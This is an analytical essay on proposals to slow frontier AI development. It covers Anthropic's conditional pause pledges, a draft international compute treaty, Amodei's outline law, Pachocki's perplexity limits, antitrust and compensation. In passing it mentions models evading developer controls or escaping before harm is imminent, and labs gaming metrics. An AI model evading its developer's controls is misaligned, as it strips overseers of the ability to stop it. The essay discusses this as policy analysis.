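In a stag hunt, a lab can reassure its rivals by promising to slow if they do. Anthropic made a tentative promise like this in June 2026, when it called for a coordinated pause mechanism. According to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic said a meaningful pause would have to include several well-resourced labs "in multiple countries". Tech Trenches calls the promise "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

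That criticism is fair to the condition Anthropic chose, but it doesn't apply to every conditional pledge. If a lab promises to slow only when all its competitors do, any one of them can prevent the slowdown by refusing. A promise to slow for a fixed period if two or three named rivals do the same, with evaluators in each lab to confirm it, would be much easier to trigger, though the labs might need the government's help to avoid breaking antitrust law. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, even a well-drafted pledge would need a penalty, because each lab would gain by breaking it once the others had slowed.

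Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level, but there were always exceptions. The 2023 version let the company relax its rules in an extreme emergency, and a later version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them, whereas under the new version it starts from weaker ones and promises the stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

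The starting point matters in a stag hunt. Suppose two labs each promise to copy what the other is doing. If both start by racing, they will keep racing, even though both would prefer to slow and would have kept slowing if they had started that way.

Anthropic's current policy contains two pledges to delay, which apply only to models able to replace its whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safety. Neither pledge applies when several labs are close in capability and one of them is careless, the situation that most worries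 people who fear a race.

Anthropic had good reasons to revise the policy. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) says that one company may be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards by itself. It cites a RAND report that calls security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states "currently not possible". The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund think being honest about these limits is better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

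But people had relied on the old commitment. Karnofsky led the revision, and a commenter on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. A conditional pledge works only if rivals believe it, and Anthropic will find it harder to persuade them now that it has withdrawn an earlier promise.

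In the new policy, Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so. The company then delayed pretraining in November without waiting for a rival to do the same. That counts against Kaplan's claim that stopping alone helps nobody, at least for short delays, because the company evidently thought six weeks of work on security and alignment were worth having. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which careful labs pause while reckless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

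### A verified agreement among states

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 computing operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs free of controls. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 model, already well behind the frontier, used about four times the treaty's limit. People could keep using existing models, but frontier development would stop, possibly for decades.

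Governments could check compliance mainly by counting chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and station inspectors at the sites using them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so a single small hidden cluster would be of little use for evading the limit.

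Better methods could still produce more capable models from the same computing power. The treaty would therefore restrict some AI research too, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. Research is much harder to detect than a warehouse full of chips, and a government that polices it can easily go too far. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would sacrifice useful AI and the US lead, risk leaking secrets, and create some openings for authoritarian power. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse.

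Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest first building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls that would let governments halt AI development. Building one is easier to defend than the halt itself, since people who disagree about the danger can still agree that governments should be able to respond if it becomes clear. Barnett and Scher consider three alternatives unacceptably dangerous: light regulation, an American national project to win the race, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. The standoff would also require each country to see clearly what the others were building, so verification would still be a problem.

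Many people doubt that China would agree. Alberto reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to chips and making sure it doesn't overtake the US. China can reasonably object to these terms, since a country has little reason to accept a limit that mainly keeps it in second place. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues offers China more, including an equal role in leading the coalition, but that makes Washington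 less likely to accept it. The US is an obstacle too, since President Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The other main doubt is whether the treaty could be enforced. Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls and sanctions, but would also let the coalition disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Disruption might work against a small country, but against the US or China it could start a war between nuclear powers. The treaty would therefore depend on both countries continuing to believe they were safer inside it.

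These difficulties are a serious objection to a halt lasting decades, but a much weaker one to a short slowdown in the US. If a slowdown set all the leading American labs back six weeks, they would lose about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. They would probably still be ahead, and none of them would have lost ground to the others.

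## Which forms of pressure are justified, and who may use them

A short slowdown by American labs may be feasible, but someone would have to bring it about. An outsider who thinks a lab should stop can criticise it publicly, refuse to work for it or invest in it, stigmatise its employees, or lobby for a law. A legislator can vote for the law, and an official can use it to order a halt. People call all of these "telling a lab to stop", but evidence that justifies a critical newspaper article may be far too weak to justify a court order.

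### From a private opinion to an order

Courts in many countries apply similar tests when a government restricts someone's freedom. The restriction must be necessary, meaning the government has a serious aim it can't achieve by leaving people alone. It must be the least restrictive means, or the mildest measure that would work. It must also be proportionate, meaning it does enough good to justify the harm. Private critics have no legal duty to pass these tests, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a heavier burden on the target needs a stronger justification.

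Judging a lab takes nothing from it, so anyone may conclude from the break-ins of 2026 that OpenAI was careless, as long as they look at the evidence fairly. Publishing that conclusion can damage OpenAI's reputation, so the critic also has to get the facts right and correct mistakes. An engineer who turns down a job, or a pension fund that sells its shares, withholds something the lab never had a right to. Neither has to prove that the lab is dangerous, just as a pacifist can refuse to work in an arms factory without proving that its weapons will be misused. Boycott organisers need better evidence, because they ask other people to make sacrifices and want the lab to lose money.

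Stigmatising employees is harder to justify because it hurts people who may have little influence over what their company trains. Mill thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By the same reasoning, critics may name the executives who approved a reckless training run, but publishing a junior researcher's address would only frighten her. Stigma may also drive out the most conscientious staff, including people like those who wrote the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

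Every citizen may lobby, and lobbying takes nothing from a lab directly. But anyone who lobbies for a halt is asking the state to force labs to stop, and should be able to justify that force as well as their right to speak. Legislators and officials need the strongest case, because a lab can ignore a critic or replace an investor but can't opt out of the law.

A halt should be compared with the next milder measure, but its supporters often compare it with doing nothing. Suppose inspections would cut the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and adding a six-month halt would cut it to 0.9 per cent. The halt would then reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, preventing 8.2 million expected deaths. If AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths during those six months, about 3.1 million more people would die because of the halt, and it would still be proportionate. Inspections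 alone would be better if AI would have prevented all 31 million deaths in that period.

Private violence fails all these tests, however high someone thinks the danger is. It is unnecessary, because peaceful pressure remains available and labs did delay training in 2026. It would be unlikely to work, since rivals have the same knowledge and an attack would discredit everyone else who wants restraint. It would injure particular people when nobody could show that this reduced the risk, and it might well increase it. The right of self-defence doesn't justify it either, because that right covers force against an imminent attack, and a programmer at her desk isn't attacking anyone. If private certainty were enough to justify violence, people convinced that delay kills the sick could use the same argument to defend attacks on campaigners for a pause.

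### Who is entitled to complain

Labs sometimes answer critics by saying that people who don't understand machine learning shouldn't tell experts what to do. Expertise does matter for some claims. A critic who says a particular safeguard will fail, for example, needs to know how it works. But like a patient questioning a surgeon, a critic without technical training can still ask a lab what evidence it has, notice that experts disagree, or object to bearing a risk for someone else's profit.

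Another version is that people who use AI, or make money from it, are hypocrites if they complain. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in "Casting the First Stone" (2006), described two ways of silencing critics without denying what they say. You can reply that the critics have done the same thing, or that they share responsibility for the act they condemn, but neither reply shows that the act was right.

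A translator who pays $20 a month for a chatbot shares a very small part of the responsibility, since her subscription helps pay for the next model, but she hasn't exposed eight billion people to a danger as the lab has. Investors share more, though not always by choice. According to Tech Trenches, the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes on 30 November, which forced funds that follow them to buy the shares. As a result, many people with ordinary pensions now profit from frontier development.

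Patrick Todd argues in "A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame" (2019) that critics lose their standing to blame others when they aren't committed to the values they appeal to. By this test, the translator has standing to blame the lab for building a better model if she would accept slower improvements to her chatbot, but not if she demands a better one every month.

Todd's test is more awkward for the labs' own leaders. According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei can answer that he would accept the limits he wants for others. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts this. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he says that the only federal bill Anthropic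 has supported did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. He suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it, which would test its commitment much better than another essay would.

Hypocrisy weakens only the right to blame. A man who often speeds is poorly placed to lecture other drivers, but he may still demand that a drunk driver not endanger him. Likewise, anyone exposed to the danger from a lab's work may complain and ask for a justification, wherever she lives and whether or not she uses AI, but exposure alone doesn't entitle her to give the lab orders.

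### Why force needs public authority

John Locke thought people needed government partly because, without it, everyone is a judge in their own case. Even experts disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is. If each person could enforce their own estimate, a lab would face thousands of incompatible orders, and the strongest or angriest enforcer would win. A public authority can make one rule for every lab, announce it in advance, hear the evidence and let the losing side appeal. Voters can also remove the people who made the rule.

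People who disagree with a rule made by a public authority have a reason to comply that no private group could give them, since they had a say in making the rule and have a peaceful way to change it. A legislature may still ban harmless work or permit a disaster.

The democratic case for letting the public decide about frontier development is that everyone bears the danger, so everyone should have some influence over it. A company answers mainly to its shareholders, and even one with excellent values can change them without asking anyone. The case against a public decision is that majorities have often disliked research that later proved valuable, and voters know little about how AI works. A government that can stop training runs might also use that power against models whose political output it dislikes. According to Tech Trenches, the technology analyst Ben Thompson described Amodei's September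 plan as aimed mostly at political control of AI.

One way to limit the power to stop AI development is to apply it only to dangerous experiments, not to ideas. Biologists are free to write what they like about smallpox, even though they may not grow the virus at home. A law that stops a lab from training a system with dangerous abilities should likewise leave people free to publish criticism, study existing models and build harmless ones.

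Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a similar choice in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared the research would create new diseases. The city council imposed a moratorium and appointed a board of residents, few of whom had scientific training. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The case suggests that ordinary people can make careful decisions about uncertain research if they have time to learn. Oversight was easier than it would be for AI, though, because the city could inspect the few laboratories involved.

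### What opinion polls authorise

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. They preferred the rules by 80 per cent to 9. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible.

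The wording probably raised both figures. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen passwords would choose the rules. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its 64 per cent combines people who want to wait for proof with people who want a permanent ban. Neither question covered how long a delay people would accept if it also delayed medical treatments. Both polls predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

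Large majorities in polls are useful evidence that the public shares the fear of AI and would support a government that slowed it. They don't authorise a particular measure, because respondents spend a few seconds on each question and never have to choose between detailed plans. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a poll of Americans can't show that the other people at risk accept the danger or would accept a delay.

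The case is harder when an elected government refuses to do what most people tell pollsters they want. Trump opposes a slowdown, but few people vote mainly on AI, so his election is weak evidence that voters agree with him about it. People who disagree can lobby Congress, ask their states to act, strike or protest. Perhaps they may also break a minor law openly and peacefully, such as by blocking a driveway, and accept the punishment. But majority support in polls doesn't entitle them to shut down a data centre themselves.

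### Amodei's outline law

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress base a law on five principles. Frontier labs would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed private firms would carry out compulsory tests. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier lab. Labs would have to wait before using a new model to help build a stronger one, and an agency could block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities.

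The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days at first, and the agency could lengthen it. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei describes it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". A control rod absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would similarly restrain AI development, with the greatest effect when the loop is fast. Suppose a lab needs six months to build each new model. A 90-day wait would reduce its output from two generations a year to about 1.3. But if AI did nearly all the work and each generation took two weeks, the same wait would reduce output from 26 a year to about 3.5.

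Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch, as quoted by Common Dreams, that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that progress could still accelerate dramatically. The figures support him, since 3.5 generations a year is still far more than two. The wait also doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, so the law would depend on the power to block for that.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives one of the fuller accounts of Amodei's proposal. He suggests that an agency such as CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, should set the thresholds. The agency could block training as well as release, without having to show that a model posed an imminent risk. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power. Blocks for unacceptable risk would be subject to a defined administrative process, which the outline doesn't yet describe.

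The obvious gap is an appeals process. American courts can usually review an agency's final decisions, so a lab that CAISI stopped could probably sue. People who thought CAISI had wrongly allowed a training run would find it harder to sue, because federal courts normally require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury. Fear of extinction may not qualify, because everyone faces the same risk. Congress could give outsiders an explicit right to challenge approvals, as it gave citizens a right to sue polluters under the Clean Air Act.

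Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make the more basic objection that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. They fear that dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval". This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the lab, so that it holds a model back when tests are inconclusive, but a weaker reason not to test at all, since tests can still reveal danger.

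Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough. He thinks any lab could game one, and says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept another for its real decisions. Evaluators inside a lab could compare what it tells the government with what it does, but only if the law protected their access.

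The present voluntary version has no such check. Anthropic alone decides when its 14-day wait begins and which research is exempt as safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began the experiment a few weeks after saying it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company should not be the only one timing a wait this important.

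Anthropic's lobbying has been much more modest than its chief executive's essay. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms of the draft that leaked in October. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of damage above a high threshold, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their work to report such a risk, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic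 promised to revise the draft after the backlash.

An imminence test, which works when the police can see a gunman's weapon, is a poor fit for a training run because the model may already have escaped by the time a disaster is imminent. The November outline is better on this point, but it has no bill text or sponsor.

### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November he proposed a joint slowdown in which developers would agree on a level of general ability and promise not to cross it until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

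He would measure ability mainly by perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, with natural logarithms. In a post quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki says he expects transformative new abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

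Davidmanheim points out that the scores aren't comparable between labs, because Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 90 for each. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, while the one that splits it into 130 scores 0.69 and seems to have reached Pachocki's window, although it's no better. Labs could fix this particular problem by dividing the total by the number of characters and using the same test passages.

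A limit based on perplexity has another weakness that is harder to fix. Mint's *Explained* lists Pachocki's own reservations, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

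Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support perplexity limits as one measure among several but consider them weaker than other proposals. They warn that labs could game the metric, for example with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high, but it could still write software or attack computers.

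| | Amodei's outline law | Pachocki's common limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal agency, using government or licensed testers | The developers, by agreement |
| On what evidence | Risk assessments, tests and reports from evaluators | Perplexity and other measurements |
| For how long | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build a stronger one; blocks last until safeguards are good enough | Until monitoring reaches an agreed milestone |
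| Who can appeal | The lab, through a process not yet described | Nobody, though a lab could simply withdraw |

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki mentions a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning, but that is so vague that any lab could declare the milestone reached. The limits would work best inside a law like Amodei's, where an agency could use perplexity as an early warning and rely on tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether to block a model.

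### Whether restraint protects the leaders

Smaller firms complain that a freeze would preserve the lead of the companies now asking for one. David Bellamy estimates that his institute in the United Arab Emirates, which develops open models, is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that under a freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere made a similar complaint about privately coordinated slowdowns. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

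How far they are right depends on the rule. A ban on every new training run would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind. A ban on going beyond today's best models would let it catch up while the leaders waited. Testing rules burden small firms more, since the same inspection costs them a larger share of their income. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, keeps its heaviest duties for developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years, according to Policy Gradients. Each of these developers would hire a licensed verifier to report on it every six months.

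Amodei says his law would also apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. But a critic quoted by HotAir notes that Anthropic's sample legislation covered any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, while today's frontier models use about 10^27. A threshold at 1 per cent of the frontier would burden many firms that endanger nobody, but Congress could easily raise it.

In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would delay improvements to the subscriptions the consumers pay for. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In a case decided in 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low-priced work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court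 ruled against the society, holding that it couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

A lab that delays its own training without an agreement isn't restraining trade in the antitrust sense, and labs publicly supporting the same idea doesn't prove they made a secret deal. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law. The legal risk is greatest for a private pact of the kind Pachocki proposes. Antitrust law is sensible here, because companies that would gain from less competition shouldn't decide how much of it is safe. If a coordinated slowdown is worth having, a legislature should authorise it and limit what the labs may agree on.

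Critics also suspect that Anthropic talks about danger to help its share price. The company filed confidentially for a listing in early June, and three days later its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on AI building itself. On 26 October Anthropic disclosed the training delay to investors in its prospectus as a business risk. Trading began on 19 November, and 11 days later Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. The shares rose 8.37 per cent that day, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

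Tech Trenches, which collected most of these dates, concedes that it can't prove anyone chose them deliberately, and that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Anthropic publishes so much that some of it was bound to appear near a financial event. Even if a company has a reason to exaggerate a risk, the risk may still be real. Governments should rely on evidence from people who don't own the shares.

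Independent evaluators may be hard to find. HotAir alleges that the outside evaluators are too close to Anthropic's founders and funders to be independent. Much of its case is insinuation, but few people outside the labs understand frontier models, and those who do have often worked with the labs. How evaluators are chosen and paid can also affect what they report. In an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and rechecked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. Congress could copy this by charging the labs a fee and letting an agency choose the evaluators. Neither the October draft nor the FRONTIER Act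 would do this.

The regulator also needs oversight. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes for pages about controlling AI but never discusses controlling the officials who could switch it off. The usual remedies are to make the agency publish its reasons, let courts overrule it, and have its orders expire unless renewed. Expiry matters most for a halt, because officials are rarely blamed for the cures a halt prevents and so may keep it in place too long.

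The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of any pause regulation. In a discussion on his blog, Overcoming Bias, someone who appears to be Hanson puts the chance that AI will soon kill everyone low, and stresses that AI would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, whose ingredients have stayed scarce. One reader asks why even a treaty that stifled growth for centuries would be worse than the collapse of civilisation it was meant to prevent. Another argues that haste causes foolish mistakes, and the answer is that this would be a reason to regulate anything. The reader replies that he would apply the argument to any product whose designers say it has a significant chance of conquering us, which excludes nearly all other products.

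Hanson's worry about enforcement is a strong objection to a permanent worldwide treaty that would have to police ever smaller computers, but a much weaker objection to inspecting a handful of American companies with enormous data centres. Centuries of slow growth would be better than the collapse of civilisation, but that justifies the treaty only if it would make a collapse much less likely and no milder measure would be enough.

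### Whether labs are owed compensation

Under Nozick's principle, a lab that can still sell its existing models probably has no claim to compensation. Most temporary limits probably wouldn't require compensation under American law either. Courts ask how much value a regulation destroys and whether it upsets reasonable expectations, and they have long let states ban dangerous uses of property without paying. In 1928 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to order diseased cedar trees cut down to save nearby apple orchards, and the state didn't have to pay for the trees' lost value.

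Anthropic's investors can hardly say that a delay upset their expectations, since the company warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down. Paying labs to stop would also give them a reason to begin dangerous projects. If labs were compensated for every cancelled training run, a struggling company might plan one just to collect the money.

A lab has a stronger claim to compensation if the government singles it out, breaks its own rules or keeps a halt in place after learning that the danger wasn't real. Compensation would then redress the government's wrong and make officials more careful. Smaller firms and ordinary employees may also deserve help when a rule aimed at the leading labs costs them their income, because they have less power to change what those labs do and far less money to get through a halt.
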